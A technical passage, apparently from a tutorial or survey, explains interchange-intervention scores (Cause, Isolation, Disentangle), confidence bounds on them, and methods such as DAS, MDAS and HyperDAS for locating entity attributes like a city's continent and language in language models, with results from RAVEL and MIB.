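The Isolation score covers the other attributes. For each of them, it takes the share of swaps after which the network still gives the base entity's own value, and then averages over these attributes. With $k$ attributes in total,

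$$\text{Isolation}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer} = B_{base} \mid \text{the prompt asks for } B)$$

The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac12\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Isolation}(A)\big]$$

The Disentangle score equals the IIA on a test set where half of the pairs ask for the targeted attribute and the other half are divided equally among the remaining attributes. MIB also splits its pairs evenly between the targeted attribute and the others, so its IIA for cities is close to a Disentangle score.

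The Isolation score is an average, so it can hide a serious failure. RAVEL's cities have six attributes, so each of the five non-target attributes accounts for a tenth of the Disentangle score. Suppose swapping the features chosen for continent always changes both the continent and the country, but never the other four attributes. Those features have a Cause score of 100%, an Isolation score of 80%, and a Disentangle score of 90%, even though they do not separate continent from country at all. In MIB, which has only two non-target attributes, their Disentangle score would be 75%. Supporting a claim about two particular attributes therefore requires the result for that pair.

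### What a useless swap scores

The Disentangle score has the same 50% floor as MIB's balanced pairs if the two cities in every pair differ in the attribute the prompt asks for and the network makes no errors of its own. A swap that does nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Isolation, and a perfect swap of the whole city scores the reverse.

The result is the same between these extremes. If, regardless of the question, the network answers for Tokyo in a share $p$ of trials and for Paris in the rest, then Cause is $p$ and Isolation is $1-p$, so their average is 50%. In the two-neuron example with the continent as the target, copying the first neuron, the second neuron or the full vector scores 50%, and only copying the continent axis scores 100%.

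A Disentangle score of 70% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The useful range runs from 50% to 100%, and 70% is 40% of the way up:

$$\frac{70-50}{100-50} = 0.4$$

The floor rises to $(1+c)/2$ if the two cities have the same value in a share $c$ of the pairs where the question is about the targeted attribute. For continents in MIB, the random directions described earlier scored 62%. If that is the floor, a score of 70% is only 21% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

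The full-vector patches in Mueller and colleagues fit this calculation fairly well. At the best layer, they scored 62% for continent in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, 57% and 53% for country, and 56% and 57% for language. Averaged over layers, the scores were between 45% and 53%. The best layer may be one where the swap does nothing, since a patch at the city's token has no effect once no later layer reads from that token. Successfully replacing the whole city could produce the same score, but the Cause score would distinguish the two cases, because it would be near 0% if the swap did nothing and near 100% if it replaced the city.

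### Why some scores fall below 50%

In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on unseen entities in Llama 2 7B. Four scored less than 50%, averaged over the five entity types, which is worse on this measure than making no swap. Replacing the full vector scored 40.5%, and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions along which activations vary most, scored 39.5%. A sparse autoencoder and a method based on probes both scored just under 49%.

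A swap can score below the floor by moving the wrong attribute. In the two-neuron example, copying the language axis when the target is the continent scores 0% on both Cause and Isolation. This can't explain the full vector's result, because that swap is the same whichever attribute is the target. Each attribute is the target in turn, so the full vector's Cause and Isolation scores, averaged over attributes, are computed from the same set of answers. Each answer matches the source's value, the base's value, or neither. If a share $n$ matches neither, the average Disentangle score is $(1-n)/2$, so a score of 40.5% implies that about 19% of answers matched neither entity. The true share is higher if some pairs had a value in common, since an answer that matches both entities counts towards both scores.

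The separate scores in the paper's appendix point the same way. These are some of the results on unseen entities:

| Method and target | Isolation | Cause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, all city attributes | 35.2% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| PCA, a laureate's birth year | 30.8% | 2.3% | 33.1% |
| PCA, a verb's past tense | 4.6% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| PCA, a verb's definition | 4.9% | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, a laureate's award year | 79.8% | 0.7% | 80.5% |
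| Probe-based method, all city attributes | 51.6% | 46.2% | 97.8% |

For most attributes, PCA did best when it swapped as many directions as it was allowed, so its swaps were probably close to full-vector patches. For the past tense of verbs, it behaved almost exactly like a perfect replacement of the whole verb, with a sum of nearly 100%. For definitions and birth years, the sum was much lower, which suggests that many answers were right for neither entity.

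There are several likely reasons. The network gets a few per cent of the prompts wrong even without a swap. The swap replaces only the vector at the last token of the name, so the earlier tokens of a multi-token name still belong to the base entity. This may be why laureates' birth years score so low. As in Hochman and colleagues' experiments, later tokens may also have picked up information about the base entity before the swap, so that the network has to answer from information about both entities.

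Sparse autoencoders are also not exactly invertible, as Huang and colleagues point out. Converting a vector into features and back changes it slightly even without a swap, and this error can make an answer wrong. For the award year, the autoencoder almost never produced the source's value, yet about a fifth of the other answers became wrong. To measure how much of this comes from the conversion, a researcher can convert the base vector into features and back without a swap and count how many answers change.

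### How many pairs a score needs

A score based on a limited number of pairs would vary somewhat from sample to sample. If 70 of 100 pairs succeed, the usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%. That range runs from about a fifth to three fifths of the way between the 50% floor and a perfect score.

Asiaee (2026) recommends more cautious intervals in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a proposal for putting confidence bounds on the results of interventions. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. To get an interval of $\varepsilon$ either way that misses the true value with probability at most $\delta$, the researcher needs

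$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs. For 5 points either way at 95% confidence, this comes to 738. Halving the width takes four times as many pairs.

Some studies use far fewer pairs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 per setting and compares the results with an earlier round that used 50. The median change in the effect was 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 5 of 119 statistical tests found a difference, about as many as expected by chance. But that study measured the difference between the probabilities of two answers, at the layer where that difference was largest. If a swap works nearly every time, this difference hardly varies from pair to pair. If answers are instead scored as right or wrong and about 60% are right, the scores vary much more, and 50 pairs would leave that percentage uncertain by about 14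 points either way.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten templates applied to Paris and Tokyo give ten trials, but if the features fit these two cities badly, all ten may fail together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by treating each distinct pair of inputs as the unit of sampling, however many runs it produces. It computes intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping each pair's runs together, and records how much the score varies.

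For cities even this may be too optimistic, because one city can occur in many pairs. RAVEL's 15,000 or so test pairs for unseen cities in Llama 2 7B come from only about 200 cities. More swaps on the same cities make the score for those cities more precise but add little information about other cities. Redrawing cities instead of pairs would be safer. Swaps take little compute at this scale, so the main limit is the number of different cities.

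### Testing until the score looks good

These intervals hold only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. People often check the score after 100 pairs, test another 100 if it is disappointing, and stop when it looks convincing. Each extra check raises the chance of being misled by a lucky run. If someone checks an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the probability that it misses the true value at least once is about 19% instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, a miss is eventually certain.

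Asiaee proposes using confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then look at any time and stop for any reason. One way to build it is to divide the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, so that the interval after $n$ trials gets the share

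$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. Using $\delta_n$ in place of $\delta$ in Hoeffding's formula makes each interval wider.

Choosing the best of many candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose the true score is 50% at each of 32 layers and a researcher tests each layer on its own set of 100 pairs. The best layer will score about 60% on average by luck. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of pairs and scoring it on another. If that isn't possible, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of candidates. The table gives the number of pairs that Hoeffding's formula requires at 95% confidence.

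| Interval, either way | One score, number of pairs fixed in advance | Best of 32 layers, number fixed in advance | One score, checked after every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 358 | 889 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,431 | 4,172 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 8,944 | about 31,100 |

Being free to stop at any time requires more trials here, because Hoeffding's formula allows for the most variable results possible. Asiaee also uses a betting method that takes the actual variation into account. To test whether the true IIA could be as low as 90%, the researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each trial that the score is higher. If the true value is 90%, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out 90% once the total reaches 20 dollars.

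With the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.5 \times (1-0.9) = 1.05$. If every swap succeeds, the capital passes 20 dollars after 62 trials, since $1.05^{62} \approx 20.6$. Asiaee's procedure starts with smaller stakes and needed 64 trials, while Hoeffding's method needed 889.

Most of Asiaee's interchange tests used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, together with simplified versions of it. For one version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, the betting method took 64 trials to establish an IIA of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for Hoeffding's method. This was easy to establish because the true score was about 99%. Another version scored about 92%, so close to the threshold that the betting method needed 4,725 trials in one run. The betting method would probably also have less of an advantage for scores between 60% and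 75%, because right and wrong answers vary nearly as much there as Hoeffding's formula assumes.

Asiaee also tried to make the intervals fail, using 500 runs per setting. Some runs checked the result after every ten trials and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level required.

The intervals apply only to the kind of swap that the researcher sampled. The simplified network that scored 99% when each unit had a 10% chance of being part of the swap scored 69% when the chance was 50%. Both scores are accurate for the swaps sampled, so researchers reporting an IIA have to state how they drew the pairs and what each swap replaced. A narrow interval also doesn't show that the high-level model is right, as Asiaee acknowledges.

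Researchers also tend to look for more failures where they have already found some. If the swaps fail on several African cities, they will naturally test more African cities, but the plain average then describes a different mix of cities from the original one. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each trial by the ratio of its probability under the original plan to its probability under the new one. Some trials must still come from the original plan to keep the weights from becoming too large.

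This avoids distorting the score, but it did not reduce the number of trials needed in Asiaee's comparison, which repeated each search five times. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 trials to show that a poor simplification scored below 70%, while a search that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Showing that a good simplification scored above 90% took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 trials, respectively.

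## Finding the features to swap

In the two-number example, the axes for continent and language were given. In Llama 2 7B, the continent could lie along any direction in the vector at any token and layer, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer, then a featurizer, then how many coordinates to copy.

### The token and the layer

Most studies of entities swap the residual stream at the last token of the name. This is the first position where the network has information about the whole name. At "New", it cannot yet distinguish New York from New Orleans. Geva and colleagues also found that information about the subject's attributes builds up at the last token.

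Huang and colleagues tested only this token, a choice they call a simplification to establish baseline results. They expect better methods to use other tokens too, such as the rest of a multi-token name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the assumption behind this choice does not hold for all entities. It fails if the network spreads an attribute over several tokens, or if later tokens already carry the information, as in Hochman and colleagues' experiments.

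Researchers have to search for the right layer. Huang and colleagues looked for features of a city's country at every layer of Llama 2 7B, using MDAS, the most heavily supervised method described below. Features from early layers did not work on unseen cities. By layer 8 the Cause score was fairly high, but the Isolation score was only about 50%. The Isolation score rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Testing only layer 8 would have made the country look much more entangled with the other attributes than it is at layer 16. They chose layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. In Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues found the peak for cities at around layer 15.

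Mueller and colleagues search two tokens at each layer, the last token of the city and the last token of the prompt, and keep the better one. In Gemma-2-2B, their learned features for country scored well in layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt was written to elicit an attribute. With Wikipedia sentences as sources, the scores were lower and the signal appeared at the city's last token in the middle layers, so the best site depends partly on the source prompts. Each combination of token and layer needs its own training run, so each attribute takes 52 runs in Gemma-2-2B and 64 in Llama 3.1 8B. Muratore and Mathis needed 1,188 runs to cover the benchmark's tasks.

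### Featurizers trained without swaps

The full-vector patch leaves the vector's coordinates as they are and needs no training data, but it cannot separate attributes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only a collection of activation vectors. Huang and colleagues recorded the vectors at the chosen site for the training prompts, rescaled each neuron to the same mean and variance, and computed the principal components. The components have no labels, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then swapped the components whose weights were large enough. However many components were selected, they were mostly the first ones, which vary most but need not be the ones that the network uses for continents.

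A sparse autoencoder also learns without labels. Huang and colleagues trained one for each entity type on vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity. It turns the 4,096 numbers of a vector $h$ into 16,384 features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat h$. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2 + \|f\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second keeps the features sparse. A classifier then selects the features to swap, as with PCA.

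Even a small reconstruction error can change an answer. In the two-number network, a city at (3, 2.1) has a continent coordinate of 3.61, just high enough for "Asia". If the autoencoder rebuilds the vector as (2.9, 2.0), the coordinate drops to 3.46 and the network outputs "Europe" even without a swap. This wrong answer would lower the score of the hypothesis about continents, although the autoencoder caused it.

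Mueller and colleagues correct for this by adding the base vector's own error back after the swap. If $D$ rebuilds a vector from features and $f'$ are the features after the swap, the new vector is

$$h' = D(f') + \big(h_{base} - D(f_{base})\big)$$

Swapping nothing now returns exactly the base vector. But if the autoencoder missed part of what the network uses for the continent, Paris's version of that part stays in the vector instead of being replaced by Tokyo's. An orthogonal map, which only rotates or reflects the vector, avoids both problems. Its transpose reverses it exactly, apart from rounding, and its coordinates cover the whole activation, so the researcher can swap any part of it.

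The fourth method, the relaxed linear adversarial probe, uses the correct attribute values to learn the directions themselves. The researcher trains a linear classifier $\theta$ to predict the continent from a vector with $k$ directions removed, and at the same time adjusts those directions, the rows of $W$, to make the classifier fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_W \sum \text{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)\,h,\; A\big)$$

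CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. The researcher then swaps the removed directions. As with other probes, later layers may not use the directions this method finds, because training never runs the rest of the network.

### A mask over neurons

Differential binary masking trains on swaps. It keeps the neurons as coordinates and learns which of them to copy. Each neuron has a trainable number, and together these form the vector $m$. During training the swap mixes the two activation vectors, neuron by neuron:

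$$h' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h_{base} + \sigma(m/T)\circ h_{source}$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}(h'),\, A_{source}\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $\mathcal{N}(h')$ is the network's output when it continues from $h'$. The first term rewards the source city's value as the answer, and the second is meant to keep the number of copied neurons small. The researcher lowers the temperature $T$ during training, which pushes the mixing values towards 0 or 1.

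The final mask has to be nearly all-or-nothing, because a partial swap can give the right answers by using a value that neither city produced. In the two-number network, copying 35% of the difference in the second neuron turns Paris into (3, 2.75), and the network then outputs "Asia" and "French", as it should. No complete swap of one neuron or both gives this result. A half-trained mask can therefore look better than any all-or-nothing mask it could become.

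Mueller and colleagues also use masks instead of the classifier to choose among principal components and autoencoder features. Their PCA and autoencoder results therefore include some training on swaps, unlike those of Huang and colleagues.

### Distributed alignment search

A mask over neurons fails if the right axis is a combination of several neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two resulting numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Copying the first rotated number from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", where the high-level model predicts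 "true". If the researcher undoes the rotation before the swap, every swap gives the predicted answer, so the hypothesis looked wrong only because of the choice of coordinates.

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation by gradient descent. One training step for the continent goes as follows:

1. Run the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and on "Paris is in the continent of", and take the vectors at "Tokyo" and "Paris" in the chosen layer.
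2. Rotate both vectors with the current rotation matrix.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of Paris's rotated vector with Tokyo's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it in place of Paris's vector and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with "Asia", the answer that the high-level model predicts.
6. Work out by backpropagation how each entry of the rotation affected the error, and change the entries slightly to reduce it. The network's own weights stay fixed.

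For an attribute $A$, the loss in step 5 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) = \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{F\leftarrow s}(b),\, A_{source}\big)$$

A full rotation matrix for Llama 2 7B's vectors has almost 17 million entries, but the swap depends only on the $k$ directions it copies, so Huang and colleagues learn just those, as the rows of $W$ in the swap formula given earlier. With 128 directions, training on 1,000 examples took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor. Mueller and colleagues train with one pass over about 30,000 examples.

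The two-number network has a single direction to learn. Its hard thresholds give gradient descent no useful gradient, so we let the probability of "Asia" rise smoothly with the continent coordinate $c$, as $1/(1+e^{-(c-3.5)})$. The search starts at the first neuron, which we call 0°. There, the swap gives "Asia" a probability of 20%, and the loss is 1.60. Turning the direction towards the second neuron lowers the loss at a rate of 2.26 per radian, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step turns it by 0.226 radians, or 13°. The table shows this step, the next one and two later angles.

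| Angle | New vector | Continent coordinate | Language coordinate | Probability of "Asia" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (start) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | −0.71 | 20% | Europe, French |
| 13° (first step) | (3.14, 1.03) | 2.95 | −1.49 | 37% | Europe, French |
| 29° (second step) | (4.35, 1.75) | 4.31 | −1.84 | 69% | Asia, French |
| 45° (true continent axis) | (5, 3) | 5.66 | −1.41 | 90% | Asia, French |
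| 73° (lowest loss) | (4.30, 5.30) | 6.79 | 0.71 | 96% | Asia, Japanese |

When training on this pair, the loss keeps falling past the true axis until the direction reaches 73°, where the swap also changes the language. Tokyo differs from Paris in both attributes, so tilting the direction towards the language axis puts the cities further apart along that direction. The swap then moves Paris further, which also raises its continent coordinate. Over many pairs, these gains would mostly cancel out if continent and language were unrelated. But they are closely related in real cities, so DAS can lower its loss by mixing them, even in a network that represents them separately.

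### Training the swap to leave other attributes alone

Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced with RAVEL, adds base prompts about the other attributes to the training. For those prompts the target is the base city's own value. With $n$ other attributes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B\neq A} \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{F\leftarrow s}(b_B),\, B_{base}\big)$$

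where $b_B$ is a base prompt that asks for attribute $B$. In the two-number network, suppose that the probability of "French" falls smoothly as the language coordinate rises, in the same way as before. Adding the prompt "People in Paris speak" then moves the lowest loss from 73° to about 44°, almost exactly the continent axis.

In Llama 2 7B, the extra terms raised Isolation on unseen cities from 51% to 90%, averaged over attributes, but lowered Cause from 73% to 57%. A subspace that changes no answers satisfies all the extra terms, so training can err toward one that changes too little. For the past tense of unseen verbs, DAS scored 92% on Cause and 12% on Isolation, while MDAS scored 1% and 88%. This may be because the past tense and the third-person singular are both built from the verb itself, which leaves little to separate. The Disentangle score alone would not show that the MDAS subspace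 for past tense does almost nothing.

### How many directions to swap

Swapping very few directions may miss part of what the network uses for the continent, while swapping all of them is the same as patching the full vector. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolation score for every method that Huang and colleagues compared, because each added direction can carry more information about both the target attribute and other attributes.

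They report that MDAS reached high Disentangle scores with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 directions, though this was not necessarily its best size. They tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions for both DAS and MDAS and chose among them on development data. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 scored higher. For cities, Mueller and colleagues fix the size at an eighth of the residual stream, or 512 directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

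Large subspaces also make the alignment harder to interpret. Causal abstraction gives each high-level variable its own features, but RAVEL's methods train a subspace for each attribute separately, and these subspaces can overlap. If each subspace has 2,048 directions, at most two of the six city attributes can have subspaces at right angles to each other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which one learned map gives each variable its own block of coordinates and puts activity that does not affect the output in a leftover block.

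A subspace can also hold the information used to compute a variable instead of the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace had two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so it did not encode the relation between them. Similarly, a large subspace found for the continent could hold the country, and later layers could derive the continent from it. Base prompts that ask for the country would reveal this.

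*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search over sizes with Boundless DAS, which avoids the repeated training runs by learning a mask over the rotated coordinates together with the rotation. The mask's values, between 0 and 1, determine how much of the source each coordinate receives. But the size with the highest Cause score is not the one that separates attributes best, so the result still depends on which base prompts the training includes.

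### Learning which token to swap

DAS still needs a separate run for every candidate token. HyperDAS, Sun and colleagues' method, chooses the token as part of the training. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another procedure, in this case the swap. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can attend to the target model's activations on both prompts. It uses these to compute one vector that represents the requested attribute.

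HyperDAS uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone. A second network turns the same vector into a vector $v$, which adjusts a learned set of directions $R'$ by a reflection:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still at right angles to each other. The swap then works as in DAS, using 128 directions.

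Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS on Llama 3 8B. In this comparison, MDAS always used the last token of the name. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Disentangle, average of five entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
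| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per entity type | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The test prompts differ from the training prompts but use largely the same cities, so these scores show that the features work in new wordings but don't show that they work for new cities. HyperDAS also swaps more than one token in 53% of cases, and training it for the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training MDAS.

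Because a method this flexible can score well without finding anything in the target model, Sun and colleagues took several precautions. Suppose the instruction names the latitude and the base prompt asks for Vienna's country. If the hypernetwork has access to that question, it can learn to make no swap whenever the question and the instruction differ, and so get a perfect Isolation score without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the base prompt from the hypernetwork, starting at the point where the prompt mentions the attribute.

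A second shortcut is to blend many tokens. During training, HyperDAS mixes source tokens in proportion to their scores, much as a half-trained mask mixes neurons. A penalty discourages it from pairing one source token with several base tokens, and in testing each token can have at most one partner. For occupations, HyperDAS was trained with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a very strong penalty. All three versions had Disentangle scores of about 94% when blending was allowed. When each token could have at most one partner, the version with no penalty did badly and the version with the very strong penalty failed completely.

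The symmetric variant addresses a mismatch between where ordinary HyperDAS reads an attribute and where it writes it. For cities with three-token names, ordinary HyperDAS took the continent from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but tended to write it to the second-last token of the base city. That may be an effective way to change the answer, but it doesn't support the claim that one particular place holds the attribute, because a token that holds the continent should be the right place both to copy it from and to write it to. Training the symmetric variant with the two prompts in random order led it to use the last token for both. Its Disentangle score for cities was 83.9%, slightly higher than the 82.4% for ordinary HyperDAS. On average over the five entity types, however, it was less than a point better than MDAS, mainly because it did badly on verbs.

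Because the hypernetwork attends to both prompts, it can also choose different directions for every pair, but a claim about where the model represents the continent requires a fixed set. In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues cut the hypernetwork's attention to the target model, so that the directions depended only on the description, although the choice of tokens still used the model's activations. The Disentangle score for cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1%, still about nine points above MDAS, so most of the improvement over MDAS does not require directions that vary from prompt to prompt. Like DAS, HyperDAS works only if the network represents the attribute along linear directions.

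### Learning from predicted outputs alone

DAS, MDAS and HyperDAS take their target answers from a high-level model that the researcher writes out in full. Muratore and Mathis instead train the same kind of linear subspace from a semantic program, using only its list of answers and its rule for swaps.

For cities, the list of answers contains the first token of every country, continent and language in the data. The network's probabilities for these tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, form its reading $q$ of a prompt. The target reading after a swap is

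$$\tau = \gamma\, q(s) + (1-\gamma)\, q(b)$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if the base prompt asks for the targeted attribute and 0 if it asks for another. A source sentence from Wikipedia asks for nothing, so they obtain $q(s)$ by asking the network about the source city in a separate prompt. Training then adjusts the subspace until the reading after the swap is as close as possible to $\tau$. The pairs of prompts are random, and no target requires a correct answer, although the main experiments do use correct answers to filter the prompts.

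This helps when the network is wrong, as in the Pilibhit example, because a training label taken from an atlas would penalise a faithful swap. Muratore and Mathis tested such cases with science questions in Gemma-2-2B. On 111 pairs where the network had answered the source question wrongly, a swap reproduced the network's own answer 85.9% of the time after training on the network's readings, compared with 72.1% after training on correct answers.

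The method's targets are unreliable. For prompts about a city's continent, the network's top-ranked entry in the list was the correct continent only 43.8% of the time, and often no entry clearly led. Muratore and Mathis blame these diffuse readings for the method's weaker results on cities, where DAS scored 1 to 7 points higher at the best layer for all three attributes in both networks. They used one list for continents, countries and languages, and separate lists might give clearer readings.

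It also leaves the researcher without a written account of intermediate steps to check against the network. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that a subspace that produces the right answers may not be the only one that does, and that it may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

Their experiments also suggest that, when training DAS, using varied source prompts matters more than pairing them carefully with base prompts. On a multiple-choice task, shuffling which source prompt went with which base prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. Replacing the sources with the 108 prompts that already served as bases lowered it by 5.6 points.

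## What the tests have found about entity attributes

Huang and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024, running eight methods on Llama 2 7B. The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over RAVEL's five entity types.

| Method | Supervision | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | none | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | none | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6% | 46.8% |
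| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over neurons | predicted answers after swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | predicted answers after swaps | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | predicted answers after swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | predicted answers after swaps | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that changes nothing scores about 50%. MDAS covered 20% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score on unseen entities and 31% on unseen templates. DAS covered 13% and 15%, respectively.

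Scores varied widely between entity types. On unseen entities, MDAS scored 73.4% for cities, about 61% for both physical objects and Nobel laureates, 56.0% for occupations and 49.5% for verbs. With familiar entities in new templates, the score rose to 73.4% for objects and 69.2% for laureates. Nearly all of that gain came from the Cause score, which rose from 34% to 61% for objects and from 34% to 52% for laureates, while the Isolation score hardly changed. So on new entities, intervening on the MDAS features seldom disturbed the wrong attribute but often failed to change the right one. One would expect this if the features partly fit the particular entities in the training data.

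In contrast, the score for cities fell to 70.6% on new templates, mainly because the Cause score of MDAS for language dropped from 52% to 20%. The language score also dropped for every other method that learned features, so the held-out wordings of the language question were probably harder.

### The newer figures for cities

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues tested the country, continent and language attributes in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer. The last row rescales the DAS scores so that 50% becomes 0% and 100% stays 100%.

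| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| Mask over neurons | 71% | 65% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Mask over principal components | 70% | 53% | 56% | 74% | 54% | 57% |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Full vector | 62% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
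| DAS, measured from 50% | 70% | 34% | 40% | 66% | 28% | 40% |

The continent scores slightly overstate how well DAS did, because even random directions scored 62% on continent. DAS closed 61% of the gap between 62% and a perfect score in Gemma, and 55% in Llama. The same correction barely changes the country scores, which become 33% in Gemma and 27% in Llama, so DAS still separates the continent about twice as well as the country.

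Mueller and colleagues read these results as evidence that the attributes can be located and separated, though they call the Llama results weaker. Their reading is fair for continents but overstates the results for countries, where DAS covered at most a third of the distance. The scores also depend on choosing a good layer. Averaged over all layers, DAS scored 75% for continent in both networks, 57% or 58% for country, and 62% or 63% for language.

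### Which attributes come apart

RAVEL's results for all six city attributes give a more detailed picture. These are the scores on unseen cities in Llama 2 7B:

| Target | DAS Cause | DAS Isolation | MDAS Cause | MDAS Isolation | MDAS Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| Time zone | 74.0% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 92.9% | 77.7% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |
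| Longitude | 56.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% | 69.6% |
| Latitude | 63.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 91.4% | 69.5% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% | 69.1% |

Huang and colleagues also measured how often a swap meant to change one attribute changed each of the others. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated.

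Better training weakened some of the other ties. When DAS learned features for the continent, swapping them also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time-zone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Tokyo". MDAS largely removed this side effect. It also reduced the ties between country and language and between latitude and longitude, but did not eliminate them.

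Isolation is an average over five other attributes, so it would still be 80% if a country swap always changed the language but never the other four. The 82.7% that MDAS achieved for country is therefore compatible with a substantial effect on language.

### Does the network store them together, or does the method fail?

The network itself could link country and language. Under the chain hypothesis, for example, swapping the country also changes the language.

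But the effect goes both ways, because features that DAS learned for language also changed the country. A chain from country to language explains this only if the network has not yet computed the language at the layer of the swap. DAS would then have no language variable to find and could succeed only by finding the country.

The MIB scores fit this kind of tie between country and language. Suppose the two always change together while the continent stays separate, and suppose the questions about other attributes are evenly divided between those attributes. A perfect swap of the continent would score 100%. The best swap of the country would correctly change the country and leave the continent alone, but it would wrongly change the language, so it would score 75%. The best swap of the language would also score 75%. The DAS scores were 64% to 70% for country and language and 83% to 85% for continent,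 all somewhat below these limits and in the same order. Other explanations could produce the same order, so the scores are only weak support for a tie.

A pure chain, in which the vector holds only the country and later layers derive everything else, is harder to defend. A swap that changed the language would then have to change the continent too, but the two can be changed separately. If logical dependence were the whole explanation, country and continent should also be harder to separate than country and language, because the country completely determines the continent but only usually determines the language. The network more likely has a separate representation of the continent at this point and a shared one for country and language.

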